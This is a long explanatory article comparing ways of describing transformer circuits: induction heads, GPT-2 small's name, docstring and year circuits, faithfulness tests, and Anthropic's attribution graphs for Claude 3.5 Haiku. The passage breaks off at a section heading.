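# What a circuit analysis produces: narratives, role diagrams, programs and causal models compared

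## Circuits and four ways of writing down what they do

In circuit analysis, a researcher picks one behaviour of a trained neural network, such as completing a name that appeared earlier in the text, and looks for the internal parts that produce it. Those parts and the connections between them form a circuit. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what a network does by examining its internal computation. Most of the work is on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

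After finding the parts of a circuit, researchers still have to state what those parts compute. Some do this in ordinary language. Others draw a diagram that labels each part with a role, write a program, or build a causal model, which is a small set of named variables, each matched to some part of the network. Each of these is an account of the circuit. Accounts of the same circuit can differ a lot in how much a reader can work out from them, and the difference is easy to miss because a vague account often reads better than an exact one.

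### The parts of a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the small model that Redwood Research studied in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, "Dursley" is three tokens: " D", "urs" and "ley". Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), the token's embedding. From then on there is one running vector for each position in the text, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream at the end is therefore a plain sum:

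final stream = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

This leaves out some rescaling steps, as most treatments do. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the sum as central to the field because it lets a researcher split the network's computation into separate contributions.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones. This gives attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the positions' value vectors, then transforms the result and adds it to the stream at the query's position. "The head attends to position 2" means that position 2 has a large weight. As Elhage and colleagues stressed, the queries and keys determine where the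 information comes from, and a separate part of the head determines what is moved.

Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. An MLP expands the vector at that position into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. After the last layer, the model converts the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

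A transformer without attention heads or MLPs can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it needs attention to use earlier text.

### A circuit made of two heads

The best-known circuit in language models is also one of the smallest. Suppose a story has mentioned Mr. Dursley and now reads "Mrs. Durs". A good next token is "ley", since it followed "urs" earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wrote this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and traced it, in small models, to a pair of attention heads in different layers.

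The first, the previous-token head, copies the identity of each token one position forward, so the stream at "ley" then holds a record of both "urs" and "ley". The second is the induction head. At the final "urs", its query matches keys that carry a record of "urs", so it attends to "ley" and raises its logit. One layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A share no information until an earlier layer supplies some.

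Olsson and colleagues also defined induction heads by their behaviour, which can be tested without tracing the mechanism. They showed a model a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the logits of the tokens it attends to (copying). This test does not establish whether the two-head mechanism produces the behaviour, which is harder to determine in large models.

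### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Ablation means replacing a component's activity with something uninformative, such as zeros, an average, or its activity on an unrelated text. Redwood Research's model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers fed an unrelated sequence to the two heads most likely to be induction heads and left the other heads alone. A model's loss is lower when it gives the right token more probability. On examples chosen to suit induction, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213, so the two heads contribute to the predictions.

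The reverse inference, that a component plays no part because removing it changes little, is weaker. The component may still contribute when it is present, because *The Hydra Effect* documents cases in which a later attention layer appears to compensate for an ablated one.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, a researcher might use the prompts "red 7 blue 4 red" and "red 7 blue 4 blue", and measure the logit of "7" minus the logit of "4". On the first prompt, this difference might be +5. The researcher then runs the second prompt, saves the induction head's output at the last position, and inserts it into a fresh run of the first. If the difference drops to −4, the patch had an effect of 9, and the head's output evidently carried the choice between "7" and "4", whereas an ablation would have shown only that the head was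 of some use.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, or an account of one, reproduces the full network's behaviour. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher leaves the circuit intact and replaces everything outside it. If the full network scores +5 on the red-and-blue prompt and the two heads alone still give +4, the circuit has kept 80% of the behaviour. This figure depends on the measure and the kind of replacement, so using zeros instead of averages might give a different result. Barez and colleagues call a set of components necessary if removing it damages the behaviour and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone. They note that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

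All of these experiments assign scores to components. Suppose the scores single out one head in the first layer and one in the second. A network that completed patterns by copying the token *before* the earlier occurrence of the current token could give the same list of heads and the same damage under ablation, but it would produce different text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, take from the philosophy of science the view that a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, their causal interactions, and the organisation by which they produce the phenomenon. A list of important heads identifies only the parts.

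Experiments can help show what a circuit's components do. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning (2024)* tests what induction heads contribute when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. Blocking only the induction attention pattern in some of these heads reduced performance about as much as ablating those heads, which ties their importance to that pattern.

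### The induction circuit, written four times

Here is the circuit as a sentence:

> When the current token has occurred before, the circuit raises the probability of the token that followed it.

As a role diagram with two nodes:

```
[previous-token head]  ───►  [induction head]  ───►  logits
 copies each token's          attends where the copied identity
 identity one position        equals the current token, and raises
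 forward                      the logit of the token found there
```

As pseudocode, with positions counted from 1:

```
current = last token
for i from the last position down to 2:
    if the token at i-1 equals current:
        return the token at i
return nothing
```

And as a causal model with four variables:

```
PREV[i] = the token at position i-1
NOW     = the last token
ATT[i]  = 1/m if PREV[i] = NOW, otherwise 0   (m = number of matches)
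OUT[t]  = sum of ATT[i] over the positions i that hold token t
```

A causal model also needs a mapping from its variables to parts of the network. PREV[i] corresponds to the previous-token head's output at position i, and NOW to the current token's embedding at the last position. ATT corresponds to the induction head's attention weights at the last position, and OUT corresponds, up to scale, to the boost the induction head gives each token.

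On the sequence A B C A, all four descriptions give B. In the causal model, PREV is (none), A, B, C at positions 1 to 4 and NOW is A, so all the weight goes to position 2, which holds B. In the sequence A B C A D A, the earlier occurrences of A have two different successors, B and D.

| Form | A B C A | A B C A D A |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | B | no single answer |
| Role diagram | B | B and D both match; no rule for choosing |
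| Pseudocode | B | D |
| Causal model | B | B and D, half each |

The pseudocode and the causal model give different answers, and nothing learned about the circuit so far supports one over the other. Their answers come from choices a writer has to make when using each notation. In the pseudocode, the loop has to run in some direction, and in the causal model, the formula for ATT has to cover the case where m is 2. A writer describing the circuit in a sentence can leave the choice open, but can also make it by adding "most recently", in which case the sentence's answer is also D.

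Published descriptions are vague about which earlier occurrence of the current token the circuit uses. Olsson and colleagues write of "previous instances" of the current token, of the token that came after it "last time", and of "a previous place" in the sequence. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, describe the original circuit once as dealing with "recent occurrence(s)" and once as retrieving what follows the "most recent occurrence". Mathematical notation does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a search for x_{i+1} where x_i = x_j, i < j, and x_j is the current token. When the current token is the final A in A B C A D A, two values of i qualify, and the formula does not specify how to handle both.

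The matter can be settled for a given trained network, but the answer differs between networks. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences from random Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. The second layer learned to attend to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in the causal model. The best possible predictor in this setting adds one to the number of times each possible token has followed the current one, then divides by the sum of these increased counts. If the possible tokens are A, B, C and D, the sequence A B C A D A gives B and D a probability of one third each, and A and C one sixth each. The trained networks came close to that predictor's performance, so for them the pseudocode is wrong and the causal model is nearly right.

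Large language models fit neither. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) repeated one token many times with random tokens in between and averaged the next-token probabilities over 5,000 prompts. In all seven models they tested, four of them transformers, probability peaked at the tokens that had followed each occurrence of the repeated token, but the peaks were unequal. Mistral's were higher for late occurrences, while Gemma's highest peaks moved from the middle of the prompt towards the end as the number of repetitions increased.

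In 13 of 16 comparisons, ablating the strongest induction heads lowered the transformers' peaks more than ablating random heads did. But the median gap was only about 0.000035 in probability, so other parts of the network may well shape the curve too.

### What an account should allow

Three tests apply to any account, and the induction circuit is enough to show what each one asks.

An account should predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. To test this, someone fixes the account, applies it to inputs that weren't used to form it, and compares its predictions with the network's outputs. Barez and colleagues propose a version with human readers, which measures the share of held-out behaviour that people predict correctly with the explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without it. The subtraction is needed because many people would guess without any explanation that a language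 model repeats itself. The bare sentence about induction gives no prediction for A B C A D A, so no result on that input could count against it.

It should also generalize to kinds of input that its author did not study. Olsson and colleagues claim that the induction rule applies whatever A and B are, and their test on random tokens supports this, though the test is limited in scope.

In a second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues hid five three-token episodes in long stretches of random text. Every episode had the same middle token but its own first and last tokens (BAH, CAF, XAM and so on), and the prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, such as XA. The pseudocode above would always return the last episode's final token, and the causal model would give each of the five final tokens a probability of one fifth. The four transformers mostly gave the highest probability to the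 correct token, which is M in this example. Both exact accounts fail to predict this because they compare only one token.

Another limit is that an account of token copying covers only one of two copying routes in language models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have heads that copy whole words or concepts alongside the heads that copy single tokens. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

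The remaining test is whether someone else can verify the account. Two readers must first draw the same consequences from it, which the wording about "previous instances" does not guarantee. They also need a procedure that could show the account to be false, such as the one in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. A claim about a mechanism implies that certain activity inside the network makes no difference to the behaviour, so the tester replaces that activity with activity from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour persists.

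### Matching outputs and matching steps

An account can get every output right and still be wrong about how the network arrives at them. For example, a second program for induction reads the sequence from left to right and keeps a table, overwriting each token's entry with whatever token came next, then looks up the current token at the end. It returns the same answer as the backward search on every possible input, so the two cannot be distinguished by testing inputs and outputs. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that input-output mappings are not enough to identify a mechanism.

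Interventions can distinguish between such accounts once their variables have counterparts in the network. For example, a researcher could run the network on A B C A but replace the previous-token head's output with its output on D A E A. In the causal model, the same swap changes PREV to (none), D, A, E. The match moves to position 3, which holds C in the first sequence, so the model predicts C. Without the swap, the first sequence gives B and the second gives E, so if the network outputs C, that is fairly specific evidence for the previous-token step. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention when they compare it with the same swap in a causal model. The table program has no quantity corresponding to PREV, so it makes no prediction about the swap.

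Redwood Research measured how closely the familiar induction story matches a network's internal steps. They gave the induction heads only the information that the story allows them and measured how much of the 0.053 loss gap from the ablation the model recovered. The model recovered 90% of the gap with only the values restricted to the token embeddings, 79% with only the keys restricted to the previous-token head's record of the previous token, and 51% with only the queries restricted to the current token's embedding. With all three restrictions together, it recovered 35%.

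The researchers then widened the story step by step:

- Adding the average effect of the other first-layer heads brought recovery to 62%.
- Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens brought it to 76%, which fits the later finding that a preceding token helps large models pick the right episode.
- Leaving several first-layer heads entirely untouched brought it to 91%, at the price of claiming less about what those heads do.
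- A final version treated three of those heads as if they always attended to the current token, and recovered 86%.

These results come from one small model on selected tokens, and the percentages are not true shares (they can fall below zero or exceed 100). Even so, the short account of two heads describes the output pattern well but omits much of what determines where the induction heads attend.

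## Case studies by hand: diagrams of what each attention head does

Induction needs only two kinds of head, but in 2022 and 2023 researchers traced several larger circuits by hand and published them as role diagrams with long prose explanations. One circuit picks the right name to end a sentence, one fills in Python documentation, and one picks a plausible end year for a war. The models are small by today's standards. GPT-2 small, which contains the name and year circuits, dates from 2019 and has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

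### Choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification. They built the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56.

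In words, their account has three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

If both names occur twice, these steps leave no name to output, but GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name in about 77% of such sentences.

### Path patching

To find the heads responsible for the behaviour, the researchers needed to know which heads affect which others. Ordinary activation patching doesn't show this, because a change to one head spreads through everything after it. They introduced path patching, which measures the direct influence of one head (the sender) on one later part of the network (the receiver). The receiver can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of other heads. The method needs a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice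 and Bob went to the park, Carol gave a book to".

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all activity.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and hold every other head at its original output. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the saved value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference is the effect of the path.

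Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through them.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference the most. At the final "to", these heads attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed name representations through each head's output calculation. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

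The researchers next asked why name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. At the token "to", these heads attend to the second "John", so some earlier head must have written useful information there.

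Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads found two groups. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", where previous-token heads have left a record of "John". The main flow looks like this:

```
at "went":           previous-token heads
                              │
                              ▼
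at second "John":      induction heads      duplicate-token heads
                              └─────────┬─────────┘

▼
at "to":                       S-inhibition heads

│

▼
                                  name movers  ───►  logits
```

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role on these sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy "John" to the next position |
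| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | detect the repeated name and pass on where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | do the same by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
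| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over if the name movers are missing |

### Names and positions

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways. Their output might carry the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (wherever the first "John" stands). To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences, in which the name information, the position information or both no longer matched the original. The logit difference changed as follows:

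| Name information | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position was enough to make the model prefer "John", but inverting the name was not. The researchers summarised the table in a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

In the formula, each signal is 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and the name signal is 0 if random. With the position inverted and the name original, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The formula's error averages 7% of the normal logit difference. The formula is the most exact part of the account, though the researchers fitted its two coefficients to the same six values.

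The position information comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Changing the position information in these heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop caused by changing the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name and keeping the position caused less than 8%. So although the three-step story describes repeated names, the network relies more on a pointer to a position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues suspected that the pointer encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John", because lengthening the sentence's opening made no difference. They did not work out how the induction heads produce the pointer.

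### Heads that the three steps leave out

Ten of the 26 heads have no place in the three-step story.

Two of the heads, called negative name movers, attend to the correct name and then lower its logit. Without them, the circuit's average logit difference rises from about 3.1 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong.

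*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later found that head 10.7 does much the same job on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, the head attends to that token's earlier occurrence and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head suppresses that name.

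McDougall and colleagues tested this account by removing everything from the head's output that didn't fit it. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, averaged over a large sample of web text. But the account doesn't predict when the suppression will be strong or weak.

Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers to check that they had missed no copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. They added the eight strongest of these heads that did not already belong to a class, using a 2% threshold that they admit was arbitrary. The label "backup name mover" describes when these heads matter but doesn't specify what each one computes. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both,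 one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one attended to the second mention.

The negative heads also account for part of the recovery. With the name movers gone, they have less copying to suppress, so they lower performance less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to this. Backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops.

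### Three scores for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the circuit C is intact and every head outside it gives only its average output on three-name sentences. M is the full model, and C \ K is the circuit without the set of heads K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
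- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Completeness can detect an omission that faithfulness misses. Suppose a network has two copies of the same mechanism, and either one is enough to perform the task. A circuit containing only one copy is faithful, but if K is that copy, removing K from both the circuit and the full model breaks the circuit while the model still works.

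The name circuit did well on faithfulness, keeping 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. On minimality, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K, though several heads' effects were not much larger.

Completeness was harder to establish. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when they built a set one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Sets built this way mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

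They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen it. Tests on random sets and whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, although the more aggressive search found equally large completeness gaps in both circuits.

Even the 87% depends on how the researchers measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes. The score fell when they replaced activity with activity from another prompt instead of an average. It rose when they removed connections instead of whole heads, and the median was well over 100% for the version closest to the original claim, which specifies both connections and positions. Scores also varied widely between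 prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Some of these choices change what a circuit has to explain. Zero ablation also removes the signal that a name should come next, so a circuit must include the parts that produce this signal to pass. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences keeps the signal in place. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which circuit is best for a task without specifying the ablation.

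### The docstring circuit

The second hand analysis concerns a smaller model with four attention layers and no MLPs, trained partly on Python code. Python programmers often follow the first line of a function with a docstring, a description that may list the function's arguments in order:

```
def f(self, width, load, size, files, last):
    """...
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
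```

The next word should be "files". A model could predict it by counting lines, by ruling out the names already listed, or by finding "size" in the definition and taking the argument after it. The researchers wanted to study the last method, so they added arguments such as "width" to make the others fail. The model's success rate fell from about 75% to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing.

They then replaced one part of the prompt at a time (the answer in the definition, the earlier arguments in the definition, or the arguments in the docstring) and used activation patching to see where the missing information mattered. The circuit works like this:

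- **In the definition:** head 1.4 carries "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 carries it on to "files".
- **In the docstring:** head 1.4 carries "size" from the previous line to the last "param".
- **At the last "param":** heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the two records of "size" to find "files" in the definition, then copy it to the output.

In the definition, head 1.4 attends to the last few tokens, but in the docstring it acts as an induction head. The researchers checked this with short artificial prompts that differed only in the repeated token the head had to match. The head showed the induction pattern when that token was "param". When it was a comma, the head attended to the current token and a few before it, and with most ordinary words the head was inactive.

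The whole circuit was tested by keeping eight heads and replacing every other head's activity with its activity on altered prompts. The success rate was 42%. Keeping three more heads raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model's rate. Removing two heads from the full model raised its rate to 72%, so the model also contains heads that make the right answer less likely on these prompts.

### The greater-than circuit

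In the name and docstring circuits, the researchers traced only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis, although the model could no longer do the name task without the MLPs after the first layer. The year circuit, described in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), includes MLPs. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. The total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones averaged 81.7%.

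The analysis used path patching with "01" in place of the start year, "32". The effect is easy to read because a component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01. The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to "32" and pass it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all later years, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years. MLP 8 acts mostly through the other three MLPs.

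Hanna and colleagues then gave the circuit the real start year and the rest of the model "01". By their calculation, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they swapped the two inputs, the score was −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

"Greater-than" describes the output of these MLPs, but how they compute it is less clear. No single neuron in MLP 10 makes the comparison, but the ten most important neurons give a rough version of it when added together. The researchers also found that the start years lie in order in the network's internal vectors. The MLPs could have used this order to compare years, but removing the directions that carried it had little effect. They may instead have memorised which years follow which, and the researchers left the question open. The label also doesn't describe how likely each valid year is. GPT-2's probabilities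 drop 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because most wars in its training text were short.

The three accounts take similar forms, and none includes a program for the circuit that a reader could run on a new prompt:

| Circuit | Published account | Activity outside the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (26 heads) | three steps in words, role diagram, prose | average over three-name sentences | 87% of the logit difference |
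| Docstrings (8 heads) | role diagram, prose | activity from altered prompts | 42% correct, against 56% for the full model |
| Years (7 heads, 4 MLPs) | role diagram, prose, heat maps of each part's output | activity with "01" as the start year | 89.5% of the probability difference |

The percentages are not comparable. Miller and colleagues looked at seven studies, including these three, and found that no two used the same testing method.

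### Statistical tests of the published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied the same tests to all three circuits, the induction circuit, and two circuits from artificial networks with known mechanisms. Three of the tests are strict. Equivalence requires the circuit to do the task as well as the full model. Independence requires the model's output without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's output. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter. To set a baseline for minimality, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them.

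| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstrings | fail | fail | pass |
| Names | fail | fail | fail |
| Years | fail | fail | fail |

Removing about half the connections in the year circuit, or about 20% of those in the name circuit, did not reduce faithfulness. This is consistent with the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, because they tested whole heads, and a useful head can have some connections that aren't useful. They could also choose a favourable set K for each head. In the name circuit, faithfulness rose and fell as connections were removed, which the study attributes partly to the negative name movers.

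The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The name and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the full model. Removing any one of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit no longer passed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

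For the name and year circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when activity was replaced with activity from altered prompts, but not when it was replaced with zeros. The study concludes that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

### What a role label asserts

None of these scores measures whether the labels are right, since swapping two labels on a diagram would leave every percentage unchanged. Evidence for a label has to come from experiments on the head it describes, and how much is needed depends on what the label is supposed to mean.

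The most modest reading is that the head does this job on the prompts in the study. The evidence is good for the name movers, which attend to the right name and copy names in general. It is weaker for the duplicate-token heads. Wang and colleagues list checks they had no time to run, such as whether these heads' weights match a token with its earlier copy.

A label might also mean that the head does the same job on other text. Wang and colleagues tested this with repeated sequences of random tokens. The two previous-token heads had the model's highest scores for attending to the previous token. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern, and duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy. Head 0.10 failed the test; on web text it attends mainly to the current token, but attends to an earlier copy when that token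 is a repeated name.

In its strongest sense, a role label means that the head does nothing else, and most of the labels are false in that sense. On random sequences, the induction heads raise the logit of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, but in the name circuit they usefully contribute a position. Head 1.4 in the docstring model does different jobs within a single prompt. Even for head 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues studied across ordinary text, about 23% of the effect remains unexplained. They also replaced its earlier label, "negative name mover", which was accurate for the original sentences but too narrow, because the head suppresses "love" as readily as "Mary". Unless an author has tested a head more widely, its role label is best read as a claim about the prompts in the study.

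### How later work used the diagrams

Later researchers kept the lists of heads and many of the labels. Some treat them as the correct answers when grading automatic methods. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) counts its method's recovery of all four S-inhibition heads as a success, since a faster method misses them because each head scores low on its own. Miller and colleagues had warned against this kind of grading because a method that uses a different ablation may correctly find a different circuit. Others use the diagram as a starting point. For example, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) asks whether the name circuit also explains the model's mistakes.

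Language models can also repeat this account. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 fluently describes the name circuit and its main classes of heads. The answer credits the original paper to Anthropic, although most of its authors worked at Redwood Research. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as directly suppressing the logit of "John", whereas Wang and colleagues found that they act by changing where the name movers attend. An AI system that reports these roles when asked to analyse GPT-2 small may be recalling the published account instead of examining the network.

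## Narratives read from attribution graphs of deployed models

Attention heads and single neurons are awkward units for a role diagram because one head or neuron can do several jobs. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that divides the work of the MLPs into smaller units called features, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then its lightweight production model. The method produces a diagram for one prompt at a time, which the researchers turn into a short narrative of what the model did.

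### From a prompt to a story

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, each ideally responding to something specific, such as the word "digital". A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They train the transcoder to reproduce the real MLP outputs while keeping few features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active at an average token.

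Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

A local replacement model, built for each prompt, adds back the transcoder's errors as fixed quantities called error nodes and copies the attention weights from the original model's run. Its output on that prompt then matches the original model's exactly, although the steps leading to it may still differ.

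From this they compute an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. Each arrow has a size:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

A target receives the sum of its incoming contributions. If one feature contributes +3 and another contributes −1, the target receives 2, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

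Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute sizes of the arrows into each node and rescale them to add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled arrows, the influence of every node on every other is:

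A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows. The graph for one prompt about an acronym had 55 nodes after this pruning.

The researchers then label each feature by looking at texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. They group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand, and the grouping depends on the claim they want to illustrate. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) formed a "capital" supernode from features for the exact word, a feature that also responds to questions about state capitals, and one that responds to "capital" in several languages. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groups they needed. The finished diagram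 is a role diagram with supernodes in place of attention heads, and the researchers read the narrative from it.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, the narrative is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers weaken or strengthen a supernode in the original model and compare the results with the graph. They settle the labels and groups before measuring.

Some agreement between the graph and intervention experiments is almost automatic. Suppose feature A excites B in the graph, and B excites C. Inhibiting A in the model will nearly always lower B, because the experiment uses the same weights as the arrow from A to B. The effects on C and the output are more informative.

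### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could find the state first and then the capital. Lindsey and colleagues read two steps from the attribution graph, in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

| Intervention | Predicted change | Observed change |
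|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken; "say a capital" does not | as predicted; the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken; "Texas" does not | as predicted |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | the answer is no longer a capital | the model gives something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" |

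For the last test, the researchers took the "California" features from a second prompt, which asked about Oakland. The result is the strongest evidence for an intermediate step. If the model had only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state would not produce Sacramento. The swap also resembles an interchange intervention on a causal model with two variables:

```
STATE  = the state that contains the named city
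ANSWER = the capital of STATE
```

The graph also contains arrows that run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two steps. One late feature lowers the logit of "Austin" just when the model is likely to output it, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The narrative omits both that feature and how much the shortcut contributes to the answer.

The interventions also push features outside their normal range. To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity, because setting them to zero was not enough. They also often had to inject features at well above their usual activity. In the capital experiments, swaps to places other than US states required larger injections. The swaps therefore show that the state features can determine the answer, but not how much they determine it in an ordinary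 run.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

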